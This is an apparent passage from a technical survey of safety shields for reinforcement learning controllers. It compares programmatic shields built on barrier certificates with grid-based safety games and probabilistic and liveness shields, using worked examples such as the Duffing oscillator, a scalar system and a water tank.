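$$P(s) = \begin{cases} P_1(s) & \text{if } s \in \varphi_1,\\ P_2(s) & \text{if } s \in \varphi_2 \text{ but } s \notin \varphi_1,\\ \ \vdots & \end{cases}$$

The union of the invariants is an inductive invariant of this program. It contains every initial state, because the procedure stops only when all of them are covered, and it excludes every unsafe state, because each individual invariant does. If $s$ is in the union, the program applies some $P_i$ with $s \in \varphi_i$. Since $P_i$ keeps the system in $\varphi_i$, the next state is also in the union.

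This argument also shows that the program cannot switch back and forth forever. After a step under $P_i$, the state is still in $\varphi_i$, so the program either keeps using $P_i$ or moves to one earlier in the list. With two programs, it can switch at most once.

### The Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that becomes stiffer as it stretches. With position $x$, velocity $y$ and control force $a$, its equations are

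$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -0.6y - x - x^3 + a.$$

The initial states have $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5 and $y$ between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable is outside the range from −5 to 5. The program sketch is linear, and the invariant may have degree up to 4.

The procedure starts at the initial state $(-0.46, -0.36)$. After shrinking the box, it finds the law $P_1 = 0.39x - 1.41y$ with the invariant $E_1 \le 0$, where

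$$\begin{aligned}E_1 ={}& (20.9x^4 + 29.6x^3 + 25.2x^2 - 680) + (2.9x^3 + 20.1x^2 + 39.2x)\,y\\ &+ (1.4x^2 + 11.3x + 53.7)\,y^2 + (0.4x + 1.6)\,y^3.\end{aligned}$$

This invariant does not cover all the initial states. At $(2.249, 2)$, for example, $E_1$ is about 1,129. The procedure uses this state as its next starting point and finds the law $P_2 = 0.88x - 2.34y$ with the invariant $E_2 \le 0$, where

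$$\begin{aligned}E_2 ={}& (12.8x^4 - 5.9x^3 + 2.2x^2 - 619) + (0.9x^3 + 4.7x)\,y\\ &+ (40.4 - 1.5x - 0.2x^2)\,y^2 - 0.3\,y^3.\end{aligned}$$

At the same state, $E_2$ is about −164, so $P_2$ is safe there. The difference between the laws makes physical sense because the mass is already far to the right and still moving outward, and $P_2$ resists motion more strongly. Together with the oscillator's own friction, $P_2$ gives a damping coefficient of 2.94, compared with 2.01 for $P_1$.

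The second invariant does not cover all the initial states either. At the corner $(-2.5, 2)$, $E_2$ is about 105 while $E_1$ is about −62, so only $P_1$ has a proof there. Together, the two invariants cover the whole initial set, so the procedure stops.

### The rule at run time

At run time, the shield keeps the network's action if the predicted next state is in the invariant, and otherwise uses the fallback program's action $P(s)$. With several programs, the predicted state only has to be in the union of their invariants.

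Suppose the room is at 25 degrees. If the network proposes heating it by 1 degree, the predicted temperature is 26, which is inside the invariant, so the shield allows the action. If the network proposes heating it by 2 degrees, the prediction is 27, which is outside the invariant, so the shield uses the fallback program's action instead and cools the room by 1.5 degrees. The shield doesn't search for safe actions closer to the network's proposal, such as heating by 1.4 degrees. This makes it quick to run, but an override can change the action more than safety requires.

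The number of overrides depends on both the network and the program. In a simulated platoon of eight cars, the shield intervened 1,080 times, although the network alone had failed in only 40 runs. Zhu and colleagues found that all of these interventions were necessary. After each correction, the network tended to choose another unsafe action, so the shield had to correct it several times in a row. On an 18-variable oscillator benchmark, the shield intervened 93,703 times, but only 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe action. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to the penalty $M$. The network made so many unsafe decisions that the fitting procedure gave more weight to safety than to resemblance to the network.

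### Updating the shield during learning

The method of Zhu and colleagues needs a trained network to imitate, so it can't protect the system while the network is learning. A designer could write a verified program by hand before training and use that as the shield. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) argues that such a shield can restrict exploration needlessly. The shield's invariant is fitted to the designer's program and doesn't change as the network learns. If the network discovers a better strategy that passes through safe states outside the invariant, the shield will keep blocking it.

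Their system, REVEL, therefore updates the shield during training. It starts with a handwritten program and an invariant for it, and the run-time rule is the same as before. Each round of training has three steps:

- **Lift:** train the network to imitate the current program.
- **Update:** improve the network with ordinary reinforcement learning. The program and invariant stay fixed, so the shielded policy remains safe.
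- **Project:** find a new verified program that imitates the improved policy, along with a new invariant.

The new invariant then fits a program that behaves more like the improved network, so the network should be able to explore states that the old shield would have blocked. REVEL never has to verify the network itself. According to Anderson and colleagues, the best verifiers at the time could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour.

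Each REVEL program consists of several linear laws, one for each region of the state space. In the projection step, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a separate law to each half. To keep a law safe while adjusting it, REVEL finds a box of coefficient values around the current ones and proves that every law in the box is safe. It then moves the coefficients towards the network's behaviour, moves them back into the box if they leave it, and computes a new box. The proofs use reachability analysis instead of barrier polynomials, which is practical because the programs and the model of the environment are piecewise linear. In the experiments, these proofs cover a fixed number of time steps.

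Anderson and colleagues also explain mathematically why frequent overrides slow learning. When the shield overrides the network, the reward depends on the program's action, so it provides no information about how to improve the network. Their bound on the average gap between REVEL's programs and the best possible one includes a term proportional to how often the shield intervenes. They derive the bound by assuming that the expected cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong simplification for neural networks.

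### How much does updating help?

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with a version that kept the initial shield throughout training. They used ten simulated control problems, ran each with five random seeds, and had REVEL compute five new shields per run. REVEL learned better policies than the fixed shield on four of the ten problems. The difference was very large on two of them, a driving task with random noise and a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

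Some of the recorded paths show how the fixed shield interferes. When a robot has to go around an obstacle, its path bends sharply where the fixed shield steps in, but is smooth under REVEL. When a car has to follow another as closely as possible, the car with the fixed shield slows down earliest. REVEL's car closes the gap faster and still doesn't crash.

The results support the argument that a fixed shield can hold back learning, but REVEL had no advantage on the other six problems, so a fixed shield often doesn't. The size of the benefit also depends on how restrictive the initial handwritten shield was. A more permissive fixed shield, such as one based on the largest controlled invariant set, would leave less room for improvement. Updating the shield also took up most of the training time on eight of the ten problems.

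Anderson and colleagues also tested two learning algorithms without a verified shield, one that penalizes safety violations and one designed to keep them below a limit. Each violated the safety requirement during training on eight of the ten problems. On the noisy driving task, the first averaged about 1,130 violations per run and the second about 8,526.

REVEL still needs a handwritten model of the worst that the environment can do. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) removes this requirement with SPICE, a system that learns a model from experience and recomputes the shield as the model improves. SPICE looks for the safe action closest to the one the network chose, instead of switching to a fallback program. Its guarantee is only statistical, because it checks safety only a few steps ahead and the learned model can be wrong. SPICE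 had 89% fewer safety violations on average than the algorithm designed to limit them, but it had some on eight of the ten problems.

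## How does each kind turn continuous dynamics into a solvable problem?

The water tank was easy to turn into a game because its level changes by a known amount each second, so a person can work out the bands by hand. Most physical systems are harder. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2019 that finite models of continuous systems tend to be either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and that automatic tools often took hours even on simple systems with four variables, so they did not use one. Later work on games kept the finite model and looked for ways to build it with less computation.

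A small made-up system shows what each approach loses. It has one state variable $x$, whose next value is

$$x' = 1.2x + a + d, \qquad |a| \le 0.5, \quad |d| \le 0.1,$$

and it is safe while $|x| < 3$. Left alone, $x$ grows by a fifth at every step, so the controller has to keep pushing it back towards zero.

The largest controlled invariant set here is $|x| \le 2$, and an ideal shield would store all of it. Suppose $x$ is positive. With the strongest push, $a = -0.5$, and the worst disturbance, $d = 0.1$, the next value is $1.2x - 0.4$, which is no larger than $x$ exactly when $x \le 2$. Above 2, the worst disturbance increases the distance from 2 by at least a fifth at every step, so $x$ eventually passes 3 whatever the controller does. Negative values work the same way.

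### Dividing the states into cells

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, lay a regular grid over the state space and play the safety game on its cells. Along each dimension, a cell is a half-open interval $[kw, kw + w)$ of width $w$, so every state belongs to exactly one cell. The game has a transition from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ whenever some state in $C$ can reach some state in $C'$ in one control period:

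$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \text{some } s \in C \text{ and } s' \in C' \text{ have } s' = f(s,a,d) \text{ for a possible } d.$$

The controller picks an action, and the environment picks any cell that the action has a transition to. A cell is initially marked safe only if every state in it is safe. The solver then deletes cells in rounds, as it did for the tank, until every remaining cell has an action whose transitions all lead to remaining cells.

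In the example, suppose the controller can choose $-0.5$, $0$ or $0.5$, and the cells have width 1 with an edge at 0. The cell $[-3,-2)$ contains the unsafe state $-3$, so the solver starts with the five cells from $-2$ to 3. From $[2,3)$, even the push $-0.5$ can lead to any value from 1.8 up to 3.2. Some of these are unsafe, so the solver removes this cell. From $[1,2)$, the same push leads to values from 0.6 up to but not including 2, all within the remaining cells. The two cells around zero are also safe, as is $[-2,-1)$ with the push $0.5$. The remaining cells form $[-2,2)$, which is the largest set without the point 2.

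A shield for the grid also protects the real system. At run time, it finds the cell that contains the current state and allows the actions that the game allows there. Suppose the state $s$ is in a remaining cell $C$ and the shield allows $a$. If the system then moves to $s'$, the game has a transition under $a$ from $C$ to the cell containing $s'$. All transitions from $C$ under an allowed action lead to remaining cells, so $s'$ is in one of them, and the argument repeats at the next step. The proof holds however fine or coarse the grid is, provided that the game includes every transition.

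The converse fails: the system may have a shield when the grid has none.

### Paths that no trajectory follows

Different widths give very different results in the example. All these grids have an edge at 0.

| Cell width | Set the solver returns |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 1.5 | From −1.5 up to 1.5 |
| 1 | From −2 up to 2 |
| 0.75 | From −1.5 up to 1.5 |

With width 3, the only cell that is initially safe is $[0,3)$. The controller must use a single rule for the whole cell, but no action works at both ends. The push $-0.5$ can move a state near 0 into the negative cell, which contains $-3$, and it fails to keep a state near 3 inside the cell.

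A grid with cell width 0.75 does worse than one with width 1, although its cells are smaller. Its cell $[1.5, 2.25)$ contains both states that the controller can save and states above 2 that it cannot, so the solver has to delete the whole cell. For widths up to 2, the grid keeps everything out to the last cell edge that does not exceed 2. It therefore loses less than one cell width on each side, but the loss depends on where the edges fall and how many there are.

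The solver deletes $[1.5, 2.25)$ because of a spurious path, meaning one that does not exist in the real system. Under the push $-0.5$, the state 2.24 can move to 2.288, which gives the game a transition to $[2.25, 3)$. From there, the state 2.99 can move to 3.188, which is unsafe. Each step is possible for some state, but no trajectory takes both, because the first step leads to values below 2.3, and from there the second leads to values below 2.36. Starting from 1.6, the push takes the system back towards zero immediately. Like the tank's bands, the cells do not record where inside them the state is, so the game allows the second step to follow the first.

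Spurious paths can leave a grid with no safe cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an oscillator whose state circles the origin forever, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. Every state outside the disc is safe without any control. But on a grid with cells of width 1, each cell contains some state that can move to a cell closer to the obstacle or to one the solver has already deleted, so the solver eventually deletes every cell. On a cart-pole, a 20 by 20 grid also left no cells, while a 30 by 30 grid gave a usable shield.

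Finer cells reduce the loss in both cases, but some of it can persist. For a satellite that has to avoid several obstacles, a grid of 176,400 cells still marked a large area around the central obstacle as lost, although flying straight ahead is safe there. Rectangular cells fit the satellite's circular motion poorly, but better coordinates can remove much of this mismatch.

Shifting the grid is another remedy. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets the user choose an offset and a separate cell width for each dimension. In the scalar example, shifting the cells of width 0.75 by 0.5 puts an edge at 2, and the solver then returns $[-1.75, 2)$ instead of $[-1.5, 1.5)$. In practice, the user doesn't know the right edge in advance.

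The grid must also be bounded, because the game needs finitely many cells. The tool puts every state outside the chosen bounds into one extra cell and lets the user declare that cell safe or unsafe. For a bouncing ball, declaring the cell unsafe produces a shield that forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast, only because its state might leave the grid.

### Finding the transitions by simulation

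In the scalar example, one line of arithmetic gives each cell's transitions. For a general hybrid system, finding them requires solving the same undecidable reachability problem as verifying the policy.

Brorholt and colleagues study this using a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The state is the ball's height and velocity. Every tenth of a second, the player either hits the ball downwards or does nothing, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce keeps a random 85 to 97% of the ball's speed. A state is unsafe if the ball is dead, meaning it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second.

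For this ball, one could write each question about a transition as a formula over real numbers and decide it, although that may take doubly exponential time. If the equations include trigonometric functions, the question becomes undecidable. A reachability tool can instead compute a larger set that contains all the true successors. The shield's proof still holds, but the larger set adds more spurious transitions.

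Brorholt and colleagues use sampling instead. For each cell and action, they take $n$ evenly spaced states per dimension, simulate each for one control period, and record the cells in which the simulations end. With $n = 4$, the ball needs 16 simulations per cell and action. For the random bounce, they either sample the damping as an additional dimension or use its worst value. The game then contains only transitions observed in simulation, so it may lack some possible ones, and the proof above does not apply.

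To see how much this matters in practice, they let an agent choose random actions under the shield for a million runs. A trained agent would have been a weaker test because it may rarely attempt anything unsafe. They also built the same game with JuliaReach, a reachability tool that never omits a transition.

| Cell width | How the transitions were found | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=2$ | 1 min 50 s | Test found an unsafe run |
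| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=4$ | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=4$ | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state counted as lost |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield with a proof |

At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not show that any shield exists. At width 0.01, the shields from the two methods largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious.

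If a million runs produce no violation, we can be 99% confident that at least about 99.9995% of runs are safe. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for an electrical converter, an oil pump and a car that follows another car. For the ball they report 99.9999%, which would take about five million runs without a violation.

The sampled transitions were also accurate when checked directly. With $n = 3$ and cells no wider than 1, the recorded cells included the successor's cell for more than 99% of a hundred million random states of the ball.

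One result for the converter shows how missing transitions and spurious paths can offset each other. With cells of width 0.05 and $n = 2$, the method produced a shield that passed the test. With $n = 3$ or $n = 4$, the same grid had no shield for the starting state, because the additional simulations found more transitions. The shield with $n = 2$ therefore existed only because its game was incomplete. It still passed the test, which suggests that many of the missing transitions mattered only for spurious paths. Brorholt and colleagues argue more generally that a game over cells is already so cautious that small errors in its transitions often do no harm. The unsafe run found for the ball at $n = 2$ shows that such errors can still matter.

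In the car-following task, training the policy with the shield in place led to lower costs than adding the shield afterwards. The policy trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, while those trained without it and corrected afterwards had costs between 10,768 and 11,791, depending on how the shield chose among the safe actions. The corrected policies did worse because they had learned strategies that the shield kept interrupting.

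### The same system with a program

Zhu and colleagues' method does not divide the state space into cells, but its results must fit the designer's two sketches. It also requires polynomial equations for the dynamics, whereas sampling requires only a simulator.

For the scalar system, take the linear sketch $a = \theta x$, and suppose that the search settles on $a = -0.4x$. The next value is then $0.8x + d$. This law asks for a push stronger than 0.5 as soon as $|x|$ exceeds 1.25, so no proof about it can extend further. Up to that point it is safe, since

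$$|x'| \le 0.8 \cdot 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.1.$$

The largest certifiable interval for this law is therefore $|x| \le 1.25$, compared with $|x| \le 2$ for the best possible controller.

Clipping the law to the control limits recovers the rest. The program then outputs $-0.4x$ when that is within the limits and otherwise pushes with full strength, so it uses $-0.5$ for every $x$ between 1.25 and 2. For these $x$, the next value is at most $1.2x - 0.4 \le 2$. But a clipped law is not linear, so it does not fit the sketch. Zhu and colleagues' language allows branches, but their search adds them only to switch between laws it has already certified.

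The linear sketch also contains a law that needs no clipping. With $a = -0.25x$, the push reaches 0.5 at $x = 2$, and the next value is at most $0.95 \cdot 2 + 0.1 = 2$, so the whole interval $|x| \le 2$ is invariant under this law. The loss in the example therefore comes from choosing $-0.4$, not from linearity.

A search that imitates a good network may well select $-0.4$. Under the gentler law, a steady disturbance of 0.1 can hold the system near 2 indefinitely, while $-0.4x$ brings it to within about 0.5 of zero. So $-0.4x$ controls the system better, but its invariant is smaller. If all initial states satisfy $|x| \le 1$, one certified law covers them and the procedure stops, even though a larger invariant exists.

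### When the certificate is too strict

Under disturbances, the no-increase condition can reject even a perfectly good invariant of the law $-0.4x$. The natural polynomial for the interval $|x| \le 1.25$ is

$$E(x) = x^2 - 1.5625,$$

which is at most zero exactly there. At $x = 0$, the law does nothing, and a disturbance of 0.1 moves the system to $0.1$. The value of $E$ rises from $-1.5625$ to $-1.5525$, which violates the condition, although the system is nowhere near the edge of the interval. The condition fails for every $|x|$ below 0.5, where the disturbance can outweigh the law's pull towards zero.

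A polynomial of higher degree doesn't help. From 0, the disturbance can move the system to any $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so $E(x) \le E(0)$ there. From any such $x$, the disturbance can also return the system to 0 in one step, so $E(0) \le E(x)$. $E$ must therefore be constant on this interval, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. A constant $E$ cannot be both positive on the unsafe states and at most zero on the initial ones.

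Zhu and colleagues state that their condition covers bounded disturbances, such as road curvature in a lane-keeping benchmark. The scalar example suggests that the condition, taken literally, is too strict for at least some systems whose disturbance never dies out. The compromise condition of Kong and colleagues, $E(x') \le \kappa E(x)$, resolves this case because it holds for the same polynomial with $\kappa = 0.9$. At $x = 0$, for instance, it only requires $E(x')$ to be at most about $-1.41$.

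### How much do the templates cost in practice?

Zhu and colleagues tested how the permitted degree of the invariant affects the shield. They allowed two hours for each search and counted how often the resulting shield overrode the network.

| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No invariant found | 40,542 | 30,787 |
| Self-driving car | No invariant found | 128,851 | 123,671 |
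| Platoon of eight cars | 43,952 | 37,990 | No invariant found |

A higher degree allows more complicated shapes, so the invariant can usually cover more of the safe states. Going from degree 4 to degree 8 removed about a quarter of the overrides on the pendulum but only 4% on the self-driving car. Override counts also depend on the network and the fallback program, so they measure the loss from the template only indirectly.

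The program's template can also be the obstacle. When the pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, Zhu and colleagues found it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to keep it safe with a single linear law. Their procedure found three, each with its own invariant of degree 4. The third pushes back about one and a half times as hard as the first at the same angle. The shielded network had no violations in simulation, whereas the network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. The linear template was therefore adequate once the program could switch between laws, but the designer could not know beforehand how many it would need.

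Refining a grid shrinks every cell, and in the scalar example the cell width bounds the loss. Raising the degree of a polynomial template gives no comparable bound, and the disturbance example shows that it may not help at all. But a suitable template can be exact without any refinement. The polynomial $x^2 - 4$ describes the set $|x| \le 2$ exactly, while a grid with cells 0.75 wide and a cell boundary at 0 misses a quarter of it.

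### Finite and continuous actions

Brorholt and colleagues' game, like the tank game, has a finite set of actions, so the designer must pick a few values of a continuous force. In the scalar example, choosing $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$ does not reduce the winning region because these values include the strongest push in each direction. With $-0.4$, $0$ and $0.4$, even a perfect solver could keep the system safe only from states with $|x| \le 1.5$.

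A finite set also limits the policy when the region is exact. The following table compares the safe pushes with those that each shield allows. The grid has cells of width 1. The programmatic shield uses $-0.4x$ with the invariant $|x| \le 1.25$ and checks its prediction against every possible disturbance.

| State $x$ | Safe pushes | Allowed by the grid shield | Allowed by the programmatic shield |
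|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.07 |
| 1.2 | −0.5 to 0.46 | −0.5 only | −0.5 to −0.29 |
| 1.6 | −0.5 to −0.02 | −0.5 only | Outside the invariant |

At 1.2, applying no push is safe because the next value is at most 1.54. The grid shield still forbids it, because the rule for the cell $[1,2)$ must also work at 1.99. So a grid can return almost exactly the right region and still block safe actions inside it. The programmatic shield checks the actual state and accepts a push of $-0.3$, which the grid shield doesn't offer. At 0.9, though, the programmatic shield blocks a push of 0.5 that the grid shield allows, because the next value could reach 1.68, beyond what its own law can handle.

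The programmatic shield's loss at 0.9 and 1.6 comes from relying on one fallback law. A game solver keeps a cell if some choice of actions can keep the system safe from there, and those actions may differ from cell to cell. The barrier search keeps a state only if the chosen law can keep the system safe from there. A programmatic shield with several certified laws recovers part of the difference, but each law must still keep the system inside its own invariant on its own.

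## Which requirements can each kind enforce?

The game method of Alshiekh and colleagues accepts any safety property that a finite automaton can check. This includes every safety property in linear temporal logic and some that the logic cannot express, such as "the pump is off at every second step". The method of Zhu and colleagues accepts only a set of unsafe states. The designer can add constraints from the environment, such as a box the system must not leave, but these only enlarge the unsafe set.

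The difference matters for rules that depend on past steps. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot moves on a 9-by-9 grid with four bombs and must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. No set of forbidden positions can express this rule, because forbidding the bombs stops the robot from crossing them, which the rule allows, and leaving them out lets the robot stay on one forever. A safety automaton needs only three ordinary states, which count the consecutive steps on a bomb (0, 1 or 2), and an error state for the third step.

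Some rules that seem to be about time need no such counter. In the video game Seaquest, which Alshiekh and colleagues also used, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The game's state already includes the oxygen level, so "under water with no oxygen" is an ordinary set of unsafe states. Whether a rule needs memory therefore depends on what the state contains, and a designer can add any missing information to the state.

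### Adding the memory to the state

Any safety property that a finite automaton can check becomes an invariance property once the system's state includes the automaton's state, as with the valve rule. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) call this construction "the usual trick" in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The game method applies the trick to a finite model, but it works just as well with real numbers. Take the water tank again, without the bands. Let $x$ be the exact level and $k$ the number of further seconds for which the valve must keep its present setting. After the first second in a new setting, $k$ is 2, and it then falls by one each second until it reaches 0. The candidate for the safe set $W$ is

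$$1 \le x \le 99, \qquad x + 2k \le 99 \ \text{ if the valve is open}, \qquad x - k \ge 1 \ \text{ if it is closed}.$$

The terms with $k$ reserve enough room for the worst that can happen before the valve may move again.

To check that $W$ is a controlled invariant set, suppose first that $k > 0$, so the valve has to stay as it is. If it is open, the level rises by at most 2 litres while $2k$ falls by 2, so $x + 2k$ does not increase. If it is closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre while $k$ falls by 1, so $x - k$ does not decrease. Either way, the next state is in $W$.

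When $k = 0$, the controller can choose:

- Closing an open valve leads to a level of at least $x - 1$ with $k = 2$. The next state is in $W$ if $(x - 1) - 2 \ge 1$, which means $x \ge 4$.
- Opening a closed valve leads to a level of at most $x + 2$ with $k = 2$. The next state is in $W$ if $(x + 2) + 4 \le 99$, which means $x \le 93$.
- An open valve can stay open if $x \le 97$, and a closed one can stay closed if $x \ge 2$.

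At every level from 1 to 99, at least one of the options for the current setting is available, so $W$ is controlled invariant. The limits of 4 and 93 litres are the ones the game solver found. (The game also forbids opening the valve at exactly 93 litres, because its bands cannot separate that level from 93.9.)

The fallback can be a short program that keeps the valve's setting while $k > 0$. Otherwise, it closes the valve at 50 litres or more and opens it below 50. By the checks above, $W$ is an inductive invariant of this program, so the program and $W$ together form a programmatic shield that enforces a rule about history. To adapt the shield to the tank whose drain never lets out more than half a litre per second, we change the condition for a closed valve to $x - k/2 \ge 1$. The limit for closing then falls to 2.5 litres without a finer grid.

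The two kinds of shield therefore differ less in expressiveness than the original methods suggest. The difference comes from the inputs that the methods' tools accept, and a real-valued invariant can also cover rules about the past.

### What the added memory costs

The set $W$ consists of six intervals, one for each combination of valve setting and $k$. With the valve open and $k = 2$, for example, it contains the levels from 1 to 95. In general, a proof needs a separate invariant for each state of the automaton. A polynomial like the pendulum's has 15 unknown coefficients, so a proof for an automaton with six states would have 90, and each transition would add a condition.

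This is less of a problem for the tank because its memory is a timer. The same two inequalities work for any hold time up to 48 seconds, whereas an automaton for a 48-second hold needs 96 valve states. But automaton states often have no numerical order, in which case no single formula covers them all.

The proof must also handle jumps, because $k$ goes instantly from 0 to 2 when the valve switches, and a different inequality then applies. Zhu and colleagues describe a system by one differential equation, which cannot represent such a jump, so their tool could not handle this version of the tank without changes. Barrier certificates for hybrid systems can use a separate function for each mode and an extra condition for each jump.

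Their no-increase condition would also be a problem here, for the same reason as in the earlier example with a persistent disturbance. Under the fallback program, the level can fall from 51 litres to 50 while the valve is closed and free to move. After the valve has opened and closed again, the level can return to 51 litres with the valve closed and free to move, so the polynomial $E$ would have to be constant. The hand check works because it uses only the plain invariance condition.

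The combination of automata and barrier certificates is older than programmatic shields. *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* (2014) uses it to verify temporal-logic properties of nonlinear systems without building a finite abstraction. The method does not produce a shield, and it can fail to prove a property that holds.

### Numbers that an automaton cannot store

An automaton reads labels from a finite list, so the designer has to decide in advance which numerical facts matter. In the self-driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's input records which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. A rule about a distance of 40 pixels would need a new label and a new abstraction. A relation between variables, such as the braking condition $v^2 \le 10x$, also needs a label, and the abstraction must be able to predict how its truth value changes. A programmatic shield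 can use the inequality directly to describe the unsafe set.

Rules that compare a number with an earlier one are harder for an automaton to enforce. Suppose that while the tank's valve is open, the level must never be more than 10 litres above the level at which the valve opened. A finite automaton can't store that earlier level exactly. It can store the band, but it then needs up to 100 copies of each state for an open valve and has to allow for rounding. A rise from 20.9 to 30.1 litres is only 9.2 litres, but an automaton that receives only the bands, 20 and 30, must treat it as a possible violation.

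With real-valued states, the designer can add one variable $r$ for the level at which the valve opened. While the valve is open, the invariant gets one more condition,

$$x + 2k \le r + 10.$$

A finite automaton can store any fixed number of past events, while a real-valued state can also store exact quantities. Temporal logics that include arithmetic give automaton shields some of this ability.

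### When some risk is unavoidable

Both basic methods ask whether a violation is possible at all. If a robot has a small chance of slipping into a hazard at every step, whatever it does, the answer is always yes and no shield exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore keep the probabilities that a safety game discards. For each action $a$ in a state, they compute $v(a)$, the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows $a$ if

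$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a'),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$, only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$, the shield blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The threshold is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could leave the policy with no action at all.

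TempestPy, a Python library presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), uses a fixed risk limit. The user supplies a finite probabilistic model, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps" and a limit such as 5%. The shield allows only the actions whose risk is within the limit or, if there are none, the least risky ones. The model can also include opponents who always make the worst possible move, and with a limit of zero this gives an ordinary safety game. Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on small grid worlds. In one where the robot could slip into lava, it had only a few accidents during training with shield limits of 1% and 0.1%, while the unshielded robot kept having them.

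Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of causing a crash and otherwise leaves the system in the same state, where a safe action is also available. The risk of the action is 4%, so a shield with a limit of 5% allows it every time. A policy that chooses it 50 times crashes with probability $1 - 0.96^{50}$, or about 87%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly object that the shield of Jansen and colleagues gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and may violate safety in practice.

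Their own shield limits the total risk by adding memory to the state again. This time the memory is a number $u$, the risk that the policy may still take. It starts at the overall limit $p$. At each step, the policy chooses an action and divides the remaining risk among the possible next states:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, u(s') \le u, \qquad u(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the violation probability from $s'$ under the safest behaviour, and it equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. In the example, let $p = 5\%$. The first risky action has a 4% chance of a crash, which uses 4 of the 5 percentage points allowed. The other 96% of the time, the system returns to the same state with an allowance of at most $0.01/0.96$, or about 1%. A second risky action would need an allowance of at least 4%, so the shield blocks it.

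Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total probability of a violation never exceeds $p$. Their shield keeps the pair $(s, u)$ in the set where $u \ge \beta(s)$, which plays the same role as a controlled invariant set. The bound $\beta$ must ensure that a suitable action always exists, so they compute it with algorithms that guarantee an upper bound. Standard value iteration approaches the true probability from below and could make a state look safer than it is. With $p = 0$, the shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues.

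This guarantee requires a finite model with known probabilities for everything relevant to safety. *ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to learning without a model. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned function estimates the risk. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

### Why staying in a safe set cannot ensure progress

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, or again and again. Since no finite run rules out later success, the usual shield never has a violation to detect.

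For example, a robot in a ten-cell corridor might have to keep returning to a charging station at one end. It can reach the station from every cell, so the winning region is the whole corridor, and a shield that keeps the robot in this region never intervenes. A policy that moves the robot back and forth between two middle cells forever violates the requirement without leaving the region. A verified fallback program that drives the robot to the station doesn't solve this, because it never takes over while the network keeps the robot inside the invariant.

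A deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property. "Return at least every 50 steps" needs only a timer, as in the tank, but it also forbids returning every 51 steps, which the original requirement allows. Any deadline excludes some acceptable behaviour, and a longer one always excludes less, so there is no best deadline.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness by changing how likely the policy is to take each action. Their shields cover all ω-regular requirements, meaning those that a finite automaton on infinite runs can express. This class includes safety, "eventually", "infinitely often" and combinations of these. The synthesis tool solves a parity game, in which every state has a number and the controller wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. In the corridor, the station has the number 2 and all other cells have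 1. The solution contains three kinds of local rule:

- The policy must never take an **unsafe** action.
- It may take a **co-live** action only finitely often.
- If it is infinitely often in a state that offers an action from a **live group**, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

The policy must give a probability $\mu(a)$ for each action. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and adjusts the others by counting:

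$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{if no rule applies}. \end{cases}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the policy has taken $a$, and $n_H$ is the number of chances it has had to take an action from $H$ since it last took one. The shield rescales the results to add up to 1, removes any action whose value is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

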